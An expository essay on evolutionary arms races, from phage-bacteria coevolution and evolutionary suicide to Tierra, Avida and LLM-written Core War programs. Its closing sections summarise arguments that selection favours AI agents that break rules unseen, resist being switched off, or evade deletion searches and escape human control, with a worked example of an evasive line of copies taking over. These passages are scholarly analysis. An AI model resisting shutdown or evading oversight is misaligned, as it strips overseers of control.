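A single pair of species can shift from one mode of coevolution to another. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) followed laboratory populations of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* coevolving with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They measured the bacteria's resistance and the phages' infectivity, and tracked changes in a phage gene that affects which bacteria the phage can infect.

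Short experiments with these two species typically show an arms race, in which the bacteria come to resist more and more phages and the phages come to infect more and more bacteria. Hall and colleagues found that this escalation slowed over time. As Brockhurst and colleagues summarise the result, overall levels of resistance and infectivity eventually stopped changing, but both species kept evolving. Bacteria that resisted one set of phages repeatedly gave way to bacteria that resisted another, and the phages changed with them.

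The likely reason is that resistance slows a bacterium's growth, and each extra resistance slows it by more than the last. Suppose that each common type of phage reduces the growth of a bacterium that cannot resist it by 10 percentage points. The first resistance a bacterium evolves reduces its growth by 3 points, the second by 6, the third by 9 and the fourth by 12. The first three are worth having, and together they reduce growth by 18 points. The fourth reduces growth by more than the phage would, so the escalation ends there.

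A fourth type of phage, which the bacteria do not resist, then becomes common, while the three they do resist become rare. A bacterium can now do better by swapping a resistance it no longer needs for one against the fourth phage. It still has three resistances and loses 18 points. Before long, the phage it stopped resisting has plenty of vulnerable bacteria to infect and becomes common again. The bacteria could go on swapping resistances like this indefinitely without losing any more points.

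This works only if phages also lose fitness by being able to infect more kinds of bacteria. If one phage could infect every kind without losing fitness, bacteria that gave up any resistance would be exposed to it immediately, so old resistances would always be worth keeping. Hall and colleagues note that researchers have found that being a generalist reduces fitness in many other species, and suggest that arms races may often give way to fluctuation for this reason.

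The environment can change the outcome by changing the costs. In nutrient-rich liquid, the same bacteria and phages begin with an arms race, but in soil they fluctuate from the start. Resistance costs bacteria more in soil, where nutrients are scarce. If the costs in the example doubled, to 6 points for the first resistance and 12 for the second, the bacteria would stop at one resistance. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested the effect of nutrients in the laboratory and with a mathematical model. Adding nutrients moved the bacteria and viruses away from fluctuation and towards escalation. Richer conditions therefore favour putting more resources into the race, as they do for trees on fertile soil.

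### When the running stops

When resistance has drawbacks, evolution can also stop instead of fluctuating. Lapchin and Guillemaud describe how host and enemy can each reach a level of defence or attack beyond which any increase would do more harm than good, and then stay there. Fruit flies may be an example. They enclose the eggs of parasitic wasps in a capsule, and they do the same to artificial eggs. A fly with such a general defence cannot trade protection against one wasp for protection against another. In one study that Lapchin and Guillemaud cite, the same host strains survived best whichever enemy strain attacked them, so being rare gave a host no advantage.

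A defence of this kind might still rise and fall. In *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, Best, Ashby and colleagues argue that fluctuation can happen even when parasites don't have to match their hosts exactly, though they accept that it is more likely when an exact match is required.

Goodman and Ewald add that some defences stop a parasite completely, and the race then pauses until a mutation lets the parasite get round them. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* enters red blood cells through a particular receptor. In parts of West Africa most people have a mutation that blocks this route, and the parasite is absent there. Biologists can easily miss such a defence because the parasite it works against is gone. But some strains of *P. vivax* have since evolved a way to infect people with the mutation, and the race has resumed where those strains have spread.

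## Extinction, kinship and policing as limits on escalation

An arms race usually stops when a little more investment would harm the individual that makes it. But selection may sometimes keep favouring more investment until the population dies out. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a trait favoured by selection within a population drives that population extinct. Parvinen's *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) presents this as an alternative to the usual account of extinction, in which a species fails to adapt to a changing environment.

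### Competing a population out of existence

In 1994 Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published a model in which competition within a species drives the species extinct, without any effect from other species. Larger animals suffer less from competition than smaller ones, but the habitat can support fewer of them.

Suppose a habitat supports 10,000 animals. A mutant one step larger than the rest suffers 10 per cent less from competition, but a population made up entirely of such mutants would have 5 per cent fewer animals. The mutant gains more than it loses, so its descendants take over, and the same happens at each later step. After 100 steps the habitat supports 59 animals, and after 180 it supports less than one.

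Now suppose the loss grows with size, with the first step reducing the population by 1 per cent, the second by 2 per cent and so on. The tenth step's loss would equal its gain, so the race stops after nine, with about 6,300 animals left. In Matsuda and Abrams's model, the sizes of the available food determine which of these happens. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, food for larger animals runs out faster and faster, as in the second case, and the race stops. With other distributions, it can continue to extinction. Their abstract, quoted in the online answer *Is there any evidence that sexual selection may lead to extinction* (2019), gives two exceptions. The population survives if being larger brings only a small advantage, or if the number of animals the habitat can support falls quickly enough with size.

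Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition*, reports that Matsuda and Abrams found two routes to extinction. Size may increase without limit while the population shrinks towards zero, or it may settle at a stable value where so few animals remain that a run of bad years could kill them all.

In Kisdi's model, the race always stops if there is some size at which the population could not grow even without competition. As animals approach that size, their numbers fall and each has fewer rivals to beat, but the harm from growing larger remains, so the advantage of size disappears before the population goes extinct. The plants in Farrior's fully shared stand lack this protection because they stay just as crowded however few seeds they make.

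A similar argument explains why evolutionary suicide usually requires a sudden collapse. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) cites a proof that evolutionary suicide cannot happen where the change from survival to extinction is continuous. Matsuda and Abrams's shrinking population is an exception because its numbers approach zero without reaching it, and chance kills the last few animals.

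Parvinen and Dieckmann model consumers that eat a living resource. In one of their examples, the resource settles at a density of 1 without consumers, but dies out on its own if it falls below 0.125. Consumers that harvest more intensively than others always have more young, so selection keeps increasing harvesting intensity. Each increase makes the resource a little scarcer until, at some threshold, the two species can no longer coexist and both collapse. If consumers harm one another only by eating the shared food, the numbers of both species fluctuate widely before the collapse.

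Chance in contests makes runaway evolution less likely here, as in Parker's models. In earlier models where the better competitor always wins, every species tended to go extinct. Pillai and Guichard (2012) made the outcome uncertain in *Competition-Colonization Trade-Offs, Competitive Uncertainty, and the Evolutionary Assembly of Species*, and species evolved into stable communities. These communities had the most species at intermediate levels of uncertainty.

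### Bacteria that destroy their own colonies

The best experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, its cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, and some turn into spores that can survive until food returns. Cheating strains contribute less to this effort but produce more than their share of the spores when mixed with cooperators.

In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheaters with ordinary strains and put them through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted, while others spread until the population died out.

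An invented example shows how a population can seem healthy until shortly before it collapses. Suppose that in a colony made up only of cooperators, 10 per cent of cells survive starvation as spores, and that this share falls in proportion to the fraction of cheaters. A cheater is always twice as likely as a cooperator to become a spore. Between famines, the survivors can multiply up to 100-fold, to a limit of a million cells. If cheaters start as 1 per cent of the colony, it recovers fully from the first ten famines. By the 11th, cheaters make up 91 per cent of the colony, fewer than 1 cell in 100 survives, and the numbers begin to fall. Only about seven cells survive the 15th famine, and the 16th probably kills all their descendants. Selection favours the cheaters throughout, because they remain twice as likely as cooperators to survive.

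In 2005 Daniel Rankin and Andrés López-Sepulcre described the *Myxococcus* result as the only strictly experimental evidence for evolutionary suicide. They also discussed medaka, a small fish in which males carrying a salmon growth-hormone gene grow larger and attract more females but have less fertile offspring. Models predicted that the gene would spread through a wild population and drive it extinct, but nobody has seen this happen.

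Schaal, Manhes and Velicer found that whether cheating occurs at all in *Myxococcus* can depend on how well fed the strains were beforehand.

### Male investment in fossil ostracods

Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell. In the cytheroids, a group with a rich fossil record, males have longer shells than females because they need room for large organs that pump sperm. In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) estimated how much males invested in reproduction from the differences between male and female shells in 93 species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago.

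They fitted 576 statistical models to the record of when each species was present. Models in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3 per cent of the total support. Species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years and an expected lifetime of 1.6 million years, compared with 0.06 per million years and 15.5 million years for those with the lowest. The result held after allowing for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to, and was similar in a second set of records from Alabama.

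This is a correlation, and several mechanisms could explain it. Males may have had less energy for survival, or competition between males may have harmed females. If a few males fathered most of the young, the population would also have had less genetic variety. Males probably competed through their sperm, since living cytheroids do not seem to use their shells in fights or displays, so the result may not apply to antlers.

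The evidence from living animals is less clear. In theory, sexual selection could also protect a species, because males with harmful mutations father fewer young. A comparison of mammals found no link between sexual selection and extinction risk. A study of North American birds from 1975 to 1996 found that species whose males and females differ in colour had a 23 per cent higher rate of local extinction. These species also recolonised places faster, so the number of such species did not fall.

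### When losing groups restrains a trait

Wasteful species may die out sooner, but extinction comes far too late to stop a wasteful variant from spreading in the species where it first appears. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage can go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of a population in about 920 generations. Even at one generation a year, the ostracods with the highest male investment lasted more than 1,700 times as long.

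It can still affect how many species or groups have the trait. Suppose each group is either restrained or wasteful. Restrained groups turn wasteful at a rate m, when a wasteful mutant or migrant enters and its descendants take over. Wasteful groups die out at a rate that is higher by e, and offshoots of the surviving groups fill the empty places. If f is the share of groups that are wasteful, then:

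change in f per unit of time = (1 − f)·(m − e·f)

Here m is the chance per generation that a restrained group turns wasteful, and e is the extra risk of extinction per generation that waste causes. If m is less than e, the share of wasteful groups settles at m/e. Otherwise every group becomes wasteful. For example, if waste adds a 10 per cent risk of extinction per generation and a restrained group turns wasteful once in 100 generations, 10 per cent of groups are wasteful. If migrants bring in wastefulness once every five generations, all groups become wasteful.

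Group loss therefore strongly restrains escalation only when groups are short-lived and rarely exchange members. *Myxococcus* colonies might meet these conditions, since a colony can collapse within a few famines. Breeders of less competitive crops create them by replacing whole plots every season. For the ostracods, e was about 0.58 per million years, so extinction could keep high male investment rare only if a species evolved it much less often than once every 1.7 million years.

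Self-fertilisation in plants shows the same difference in speed, although it is not a form of rivalry. Botany One's *Does self fertilization rescue populations or increase the risk of extinction* reports that it can evolve within a few generations when pollinators decline, and may rescue the population, but that lineages which adopt it are more likely to die out in the long run.

Competition with other species can make wasteful species go extinct sooner. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007), in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled animals that divide their energy between fighting and reproduction. Each species has an "incentive", which plays the same role as decisiveness in the budget formula. With an incentive of 0.1, a species living alone ends up putting 9 per cent of its energy into fighting, which reduces its numbers only slightly.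 When it competes with a similar species that never fights, the fighting species dies out before its investment reaches that level.

They then simulated many evolving species. Among survivors, the median incentive was about half its starting value when each species lived alone, and about a quarter when species competed. Extinction lowered the median because incentives depend on a species' way of life, which stays fixed in the model while selection changes how much its members fight. For comparison, lowering r from 4 to 1 in the budget formula reduces the share that each member of a very large group commits from 0.80 to 0.50.

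### Competing with relatives

Restraint can also evolve without any group dying out if rivals are relatives. Relatedness, R, measures how much more likely two individuals are to share genes than two drawn at random from the competing population. It is 0 for strangers, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

In the budget formula, a male who invests more in weapons raises his chance of mating but lowers his chance of surviving. Any mating he gains is one that his rivals lose. If they are related to him by R, each mating they lose is worth R of a mating to his own genes, so his net gain is only 1 − R. His lower chance of survival affects him as before. The balance between gain and loss becomes:

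(1 − R)·(r/x)·(1 − 1/n) = 1/(1 − x)

Solving for x gives the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS):

x = r(n − 1)(1 − R) / (n + r(n − 1)(1 − R))

For ten contestants, the share of the budget that each commits is:

| Relatedness | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 20 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 (half-siblings) | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 (full siblings) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
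| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1 (clones) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relatedness R has the same effect as multiplying the contest's decisiveness, r, by 1 − R, so competing against brothers is equivalent to halving r. This makes little difference when r is large. With r at 100, ten brothers still commit 98 per cent of their budgets, and only contestants that are almost clones hold back much.

Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately until they starve, then join into a slug that crawls to a better place. Rankin and colleagues note that slugs of several clones migrate less well than slugs of a single clone, which suggests that conflict between the clones slows the slug down.

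### When relatives compete mainly with one another

Brothers who restrain themselves survive better and can father more young between them. This benefits their shared genes only if the extra young take places that strangers' young would have had. If the young all compete for the same few places nearby, the extra offspring displace relatives instead.

Let a be the share of the young's competition that takes place within the group. Let G be the average relatedness in the group, counting each male's relatedness of 1 to himself, so that G = (1 + (n − 1)R)/n. Dividing each male's output by the average output of the males whose young compete with his gives:

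x/(1 − x) = r(1 − G) / (1 − a·G)

When a is 0, this is the same as the formula above. When a is 1, relatedness cancels out and x is r/(1 + r) for any group except perfect clones. Ten brothers in a contest with r = 4 commit 0.64 of their budgets if none of the competition is local, 0.71 if half of it is, and 0.80 if all of it is, at which point they restrain themselves no more than strangers would.

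Wingless fig wasps come close to this last case. Brothers may fight over the females in the fig where they all hatched, and the survivors will mate with those females anyway, so a male who spares his brother adds few offspring to the family. In 2001 Stuart West and colleagues compared fig wasp species and found no link between how closely related males were and how much they fought, but males fought less in species where they had more opportunities to mate.

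### Policing and shared reproduction

Group members can also restrain rivalry by making it unprofitable. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In a colony whose queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.15 to another worker's sons. She would benefit most from laying her own eggs, but she benefits more from the queen's eggs than from other workers' eggs. Workers therefore eat one another's eggs, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. If the queen had mated only once, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons would be 0.375, and she would have no such reason to destroy their eggs.

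Less successful policing may limit a colony's growth. Rankin and colleagues point out that workers who lay eggs do less work, and that yellowjacket wasp species with more conflict over who produces the males tend to have smaller colonies. Small colony size could also cause more conflict, if workers can get away with it more easily in a small colony.

Policing can be added to the budget formula by supposing that the group divides a share q of its reproduction equally, whatever each member has invested in rivalry. The balance point then moves exactly as it would with a relatedness of q, because only the remaining 1 − q depends on winning. Equal division also protects members who do not compete. As with the random matings described earlier, they do better than the others if the others all invest more than 1 − q. If the group shares out 90 per cent of its reproduction equally, its members therefore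 cannot all settle at an investment above 10 per cent, even though the formula's balance point for ten contestants with r = 4 is 26 per cent at that level of sharing.

Organisms without brains can also police cheaters. Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011) reports an experiment in which cooperating strains of *Myxococcus* evolved the ability to suppress cheaters.

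Nearly all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is close to 1, and a liver cell can pass on its genes only by helping the body produce eggs or sperm. Queller and Strassmann define an organism by high cooperation and very little conflict among its parts. Some conflict remains. They describe genes that make sperm poison other sperm carrying a different version of the gene, and genes elsewhere in the genome that evolved to suppress the poison. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, usually pass to the next generation only through the mother. In some plants they stop pollen production, and genes in the nucleus restore it.

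Cancer begins when mutations allow a cell to keep dividing. The cell is still nearly a clone of its neighbours, but it differs from them in the genes that control division, so kinship no longer restrains it. Its descendants compete with one another and with healthy cells for space and nutrients, and the fastest-growing ones take over. The body's defences include limits on how often a cell can divide, the self-destruction of damaged cells, and immune attacks on some tumours. These defences evolved because bodies that controlled their cells left more offspring. Selection for them is weaker in old age, when most of an animal's reproduction is over.

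A tumour normally dies with its host, so whatever it has evolved is lost. Transmissible cancers are the exception because they can outlive a host by spreading to another. One spreads between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and another between dogs when they mate. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, cites such cancers as evidence that a lineage arising inside an individual can form a separate population that evolves by natural selection.

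### Rivalry between larger units

Suppressing rivalry inside a group frees resources, but the group may then use them against other groups. Neighbouring colonies of pavement ants, for instance, fight battles involving thousands of workers. Workers have few or no young of their own, so in the condition for a fight to the death, their own future, F, is close to zero, and even a small benefit to the colony can make the risk worthwhile. A honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in its skin.

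Suppose that ten unrelated colonies each have 1,000 units of food and compete with one another in a contest with r = 4. If rivalry among the workers uses up 31 per cent of the food, as it would for ten full siblings with r = 1, each colony has 690 units left. It uses 78 per cent of those against its neighbours and raises brood with the other 150. If every colony suppresses its internal rivalry completely, each puts 783 of its 1,000 units into the contest between colonies and has 217 left for brood. Each colony raises 45 per cent more brood, but 78 per cent of the food that policing saved goes into the contest between colonies.

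## Competition among self-replicating programs

Researchers can start a population of self-replicating computer programs from one ancestor and follow its descendants, whereas biologists usually find an arms race already under way, as with the newts and snakes, and have to infer how it began. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* lists replication, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success as the requirements for selection. A program replicates by writing a copy of its code elsewhere in memory, and copying errors create variation. Reproductive success differs because programs compete for limited memory and processor time.

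### Tierra

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray created a simulated computer called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, where Ray placed one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Each copy got its own simulated processor, and the system ran the programs in turn. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, the system began to kill programs, generally the oldest first, though a program that kept making errors died sooner. Random changes occurred about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

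The ancestor had to run 839 instructions to make its first copy, about ten for each instruction copied, so a shorter program could copy itself sooner. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short ones leave more descendants. In later runs, programs shrank to as few as 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps to copy themselves. In other runs, the shrinking stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change would make those programs faster.

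Competition therefore made these programs smaller, whereas competition for light makes trees larger, because a Tierran program gets more memory by copying itself quickly.

How program length evolved depended on how Ray allocated processor time. When he gave long programs more time per instruction, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. When he gave time in proportion to length, most programs stayed at about 80 instructions for a long period, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within a million or two simulated instructions.

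Two communities died out after their programs had grown still longer. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged. At the rates above, about 3 to 8 per cent of an 80-instruction program's offspring would contain a copying error, compared with about 33 to 63 per cent for a 1,000-instruction program. Eventually almost no program could produce a working copy. The extinctions were a case of evolutionary suicide if selection had favoured the longer programs, but Ray did not establish why the programs grew.

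### Parasites in Tierra

Ray had not written any code for attack or defence, but parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The first kind could arise from a single-bit error. Short patterns of instructions mark the parts of a Tierran program, and the error changed the marker for the copying code so that it matched the marker for the program's end. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacked the copying code.

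Such an offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could use a nearby host's copying code, because Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code, though not to overwrite it. These parasites had only about half as much code to copy, so they could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts, according to Ray (1996), in *parasites*. They harmed hosts only by competing with them for memory. As hosts became scarce, parasites failed to find copying code and died, and the hosts recovered.

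Some 79-instruction programs then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasites. Ray tested 15 parasites, each 51 instructions long, against one resistant type, and only one of the parasites could persist alongside it.

Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying code, the host's code took over the parasite's processor and made it copy the host. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved to rely on neighbours of the same kind to reproduce. This let them shrink to 61 instructions but exposed them to 27-instruction cheaters that settled between neighbours and captured their processors.

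### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Avida, a later system, lets researchers repeat an evolutionary experiment many times. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes Avida experiments in which hosts had to perform logical operations to obtain the resources they needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect a host only if they had at least one operation in common, and the parasite then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

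The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. All the hosts began with the simplest of nine operations, and harder ones brought no extra resources. The hardest, EQU, compares two binary numbers and takes nearly 20 precisely arranged instructions. It evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without.

Zaman and colleagues rejected an escalating arms race as a sufficient explanation. A harder operation does not protect a host from parasites that perform the same operation, nor does it let a parasite infect hosts that use easier ones. Hosts could have kept switching between two easy operations, as water fleas and bacteria cycle between common and rare types.

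Parasites kept the ability to infect earlier hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five operations, while most hosts performed one. A host that returned to an old operation would meet parasites that could still infect it, so it did better with a new one, which was usually harder. To test this explanation, the researchers repeatedly reduced each side to a single mutant, which removed most of the parasites' advantage in keeping old abilities. The hosts then evolved no greater complexity than hosts without parasites.

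Hosts became more complex when their parasites evolved in response to them than when they faced a fixed mixture of parasites or a recording of how the parasites had changed in an earlier run. Hosts in those two conditions still became more complex than hosts without parasites.

### Digital Red Queen

Tierra's language was designed for evolution and has only 32 instructions. Ray thought programs written for an older game, Core War, probably could not evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. The game's language, Redcode, has few basic commands but about 10¹¹ possible instructions by Ray's count, which includes the numbers attached to each command.

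In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) got round this problem by having a large language model, an AI system that can write code, propose the changes. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Larger models did not do noticeably better in early tests.

Core War, which dates from 1984, puts two or more programs called warriors into a circular memory. Each warrior tries to crash its rivals while continuing to run. It can overwrite their code with an instruction that stops any process executing it, copy itself to several places, or search for opponents before attacking. A warrior can also split into many processes, and it is eliminated only when all of them have stopped. Kumar and colleagues used a memory of 8,000 positions and limited warriors to 100 instructions of source code and battles to 80,000 steps.

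Their scoring rule spreads a fixed number of points evenly over the steps of a match and splits each step's share equally among the warriors still running. In a duel the total is 2. If one warrior crashes the other halfway through, the winner gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 for the second, and the loser gets 0.5. If both survive to the end, each gets 1.

In each round of evolution, the language model writes new warriors or modifies existing ones, which then fight the champions of earlier rounds. An algorithm groups the warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. This preserves unusual warriors that might lead to better ones. The best warrior overall becomes the round's champion and joins the opponents for the next round.

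Before running successive rounds, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of the human-written ones, but each beat or tied only 28 per cent on average. Most were specialists that did well against the opponent they had evolved to fight.

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. The researchers report 1,920 groups of warriors for the full version, which implies 20 rounds per run. They describe each new warrior as facing all its predecessors, but the longest history they report testing is ten champions, so warriors in later rounds may have faced only the ten most recent.

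They measured three things:

- **General strength.** They tested warriors against 317 human-written programs that had not been used as opponents during evolution. The average share that a warrior beat or tied rose over the rounds. One of the best beat 80 per cent and tied another 4 per cent.
- **Convergence.** Warriors from different runs became more alike in how they scored against each human opponent, but their code did not become more alike. The trend was weak, visible only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.
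- **Cycling.** A cycle is a set of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Facing ten previous champions instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent.

Bacteria evolving against phages could drop a resistance they no longer needed, but the rules of Digital Red Queen keep old opponents in the contest, so a warrior that can no longer beat them loses points. In Avida, the parasites evolved to keep their old abilities without such a rule.

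Digital Red Queen is not a full arms race, because each new warrior adapts to earlier champions that never change. Sakana AI carried out the work with MIT, and its online account, *Digital Red Queen*, suggests letting whole populations evolve at the same time.

### Mixing language models

A single language model may overlook some kinds of warrior however many it writes. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, therefore ran the same method on four linked computers, each using a different model (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). After each round, the computers shared their champions, which became opponents for the others' warriors and sometimes starting points for new ones. They compared this arrangement with four linked copies of one model and with one model working alone. Each arrangement made about 250 requests to language models per round.

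| Arrangement | Share of warrior types found | Combined score of the best warrior of each type |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The mixed group found more types of warrior. Each model's best results on general strength were 2.5 to 16 percentage points higher in the mixed group than in a group of its own copies. But results varied considerably between runs, and one comparison appears to rest on a single run.

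The combined scores are harder to trust. A warrior's score depends on its opponents, and Donaghy and Rastogi do not specify a common set of opponents for comparing the three arrangements. According to the caption of their graph, the four copies of one model finish ahead, which contradicts the table. Their results suggest that the source of new variants affects how widely evolution explores the game, but do not show that mixing models makes rivalry more intense.

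### What evolved and what the designers imposed

| Experiment | Imposed by the designers | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Size of memory, processor time for each length of program, ability to run others' code | Shorter programs, parasites, resistance, capture of parasites' processors |
| Avida | Parasites' 80 per cent share, infection through a shared operation | Harder operations in hosts, ability to infect many hosts in parasites |
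| Digital Red Queen | Score for outlasting rivals, size of memory, unchanging past champions | Generally stronger warriors, new mixtures of tactics |

Parasitism evolved in Tierra, but *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that in Avida a free-living program cannot evolve into a parasite, or a parasite into a free-living program. The large loss that an infected host suffers is also a preset value in Avida, so it is not evidence of how harmful parasites tend to become.

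Digital Red Queen is further from natural selection. A warrior may copy itself in memory as a tactic, but those copies are not its descendants in the next round. The researchers' software selects which warriors survive, and the language model, which does not evolve, writes their successors.

When memory is fixed, one program's gain is another's loss. If all the programs in a full Tierran memory copy themselves faster, the system has to kill programs faster too. Points in Core War are also fixed, and warriors cannot earn any by cooperating on useful work or by leaving each other alone to do something else.

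### How much effort went into rivalry

None of these researchers measured the share of processor time that programs use for attack and defence instead of reproduction or other work. Ecologists can estimate the comparable figure for a forest, which is the share of its growth that becomes wood.

Ray's figures allow a rough estimate of how much work one defence added. The ancestor measured its own length only before its first copy, which took 839 instructions, while each later copy took 813. Hyper-parasites measured themselves again after every copy, which let them capture a parasite's processor. If this also took the extra 26 instructions, the defence added about 3 per cent to the work of making each copy. The 79-instruction programs were resistant without being longer than the ancestor. So Tierra's programs could evolve elaborate ways of exploiting one another while still using most of their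 processor time to copy themselves.

In Avida, Zaman and colleagues measured how difficult the hosts' operations were, but not the share of processor time those operations used. The operations also fed the hosts, so even that share would include time spent on feeding as well as on escaping parasites.

Warriors in Core War use all their instructions to fight because the rules leave them nothing else to do. Unlike the males in the budget formula, a warrior loses nothing by this, so full investment is best however decisive the contest is. In *Import AI 440*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that he expects competition of this kind to drive broad improvement in AI systems, but the Core War experiment cannot show how much of their effort those systems would put into competing.

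Researchers could measure this in a system like Avida by giving programs a fixed amount of processor time to divide between reproducing and competing for a shared prize. They could then compare the division that evolves with the one the budget formula predicts.

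## Whether selection would push AI systems into total rivalry

Warriors in Core War do nothing but fight because the game gives them nothing else to do. An AI system can also write software, answer questions or earn money, so selection would push it towards rivalry only as far as rivalry produces more copies of it than those activities do. Researchers disagree about how far that is, and about whether selection acts on AI in the way it acts on trees and stags. Much of the argument concerns evolvable AI, which copies itself with inherited variation and so undergoes selection.

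### Selection on software

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the case that prompted much of the current debate. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

- variation, meaning that individuals differ in their traits;
- retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones;
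- differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others.

He argues that AI will meet all three. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs, developers build new systems from earlier code, data and designs, and people keep the systems that serve them best. None of this requires a system to reproduce as an animal does. Web browsers are one of his examples. Chrome attracted users with new features, its rivals imitated it, and Internet Explorer died out.

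Hendrycks supports the conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next and contains nothing about genes. If z is the trait, w the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the difference between a system and its copies, then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of changes made during copying. Suppose half of all AI agents will bend rules to finish a job (z = 1) and half will not (z = 0). Users make three copies of each rule-bender and one copy of each other agent. Selection alone then raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75. But if developers retrain every copy of a rule-bender to be a third less willing to bend rules, the copying term is −0.25 and the average stays at 0.5. AI can therefore meet all three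 conditions without becoming more selfish, if developers correct each generation enough.

Hendrycks doubts that developers will select for unselfish AI systems, because companies and armed forces compete. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. An agent that its owner cannot easily switch off is more likely to survive than one with a convenient off switch. He calls such behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this.

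He also warns that arms races among AIs could waste resources and lock the systems in perpetual conflict, harming both them and people, but he does not estimate how much they would waste. The agent that breaks the law wins because it has more options, and it need not put more resources into competing than its rivals do, so selection for weak scruples is different from selection for total commitment.

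### Bred or escaped

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems succeed and control their reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, the systems that copy themselves most successfully become common, as programs did in the Tierra simulation, and human control erodes. Müller and his colleagues expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, because digital evolution has produced them even in very simple programs.

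They do not think breeding is safe either. People have bred cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. They also argue that a self-replicating system would not have to be intelligent to be dangerous, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI also uses resources that people need, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert some of them.

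The researchers add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unsupervised copies of a program are running, and a monthly search deletes 99 per cent of them. The survivors multiply 50-fold before the next search, so the population halves each month. One copy has a change that lets 10 per cent of its line survive each search, so that line grows fivefold each month. The searches seem to be working for six months, as the total falls to about 31,000, but by then half of the remaining copies belong to the new line. Two months later the total is about 395,000, and 99 per cent of the copies belong to the new line.

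A program that uses resources to hide has fewer left to copy itself, so selection for evasion is limited, as selection for defence is in prey.

### Races that use up what they win

Older arguments about unchecked competition do not depend on AI. The economist Robin Hanson modelled the settlement of space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonies grow at "oases" such as stars, then launch seeds to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land takes it. Colonists differ in what they want, and after a long time the lineages at the leading edge are those whose choices spread them outwards fastest.

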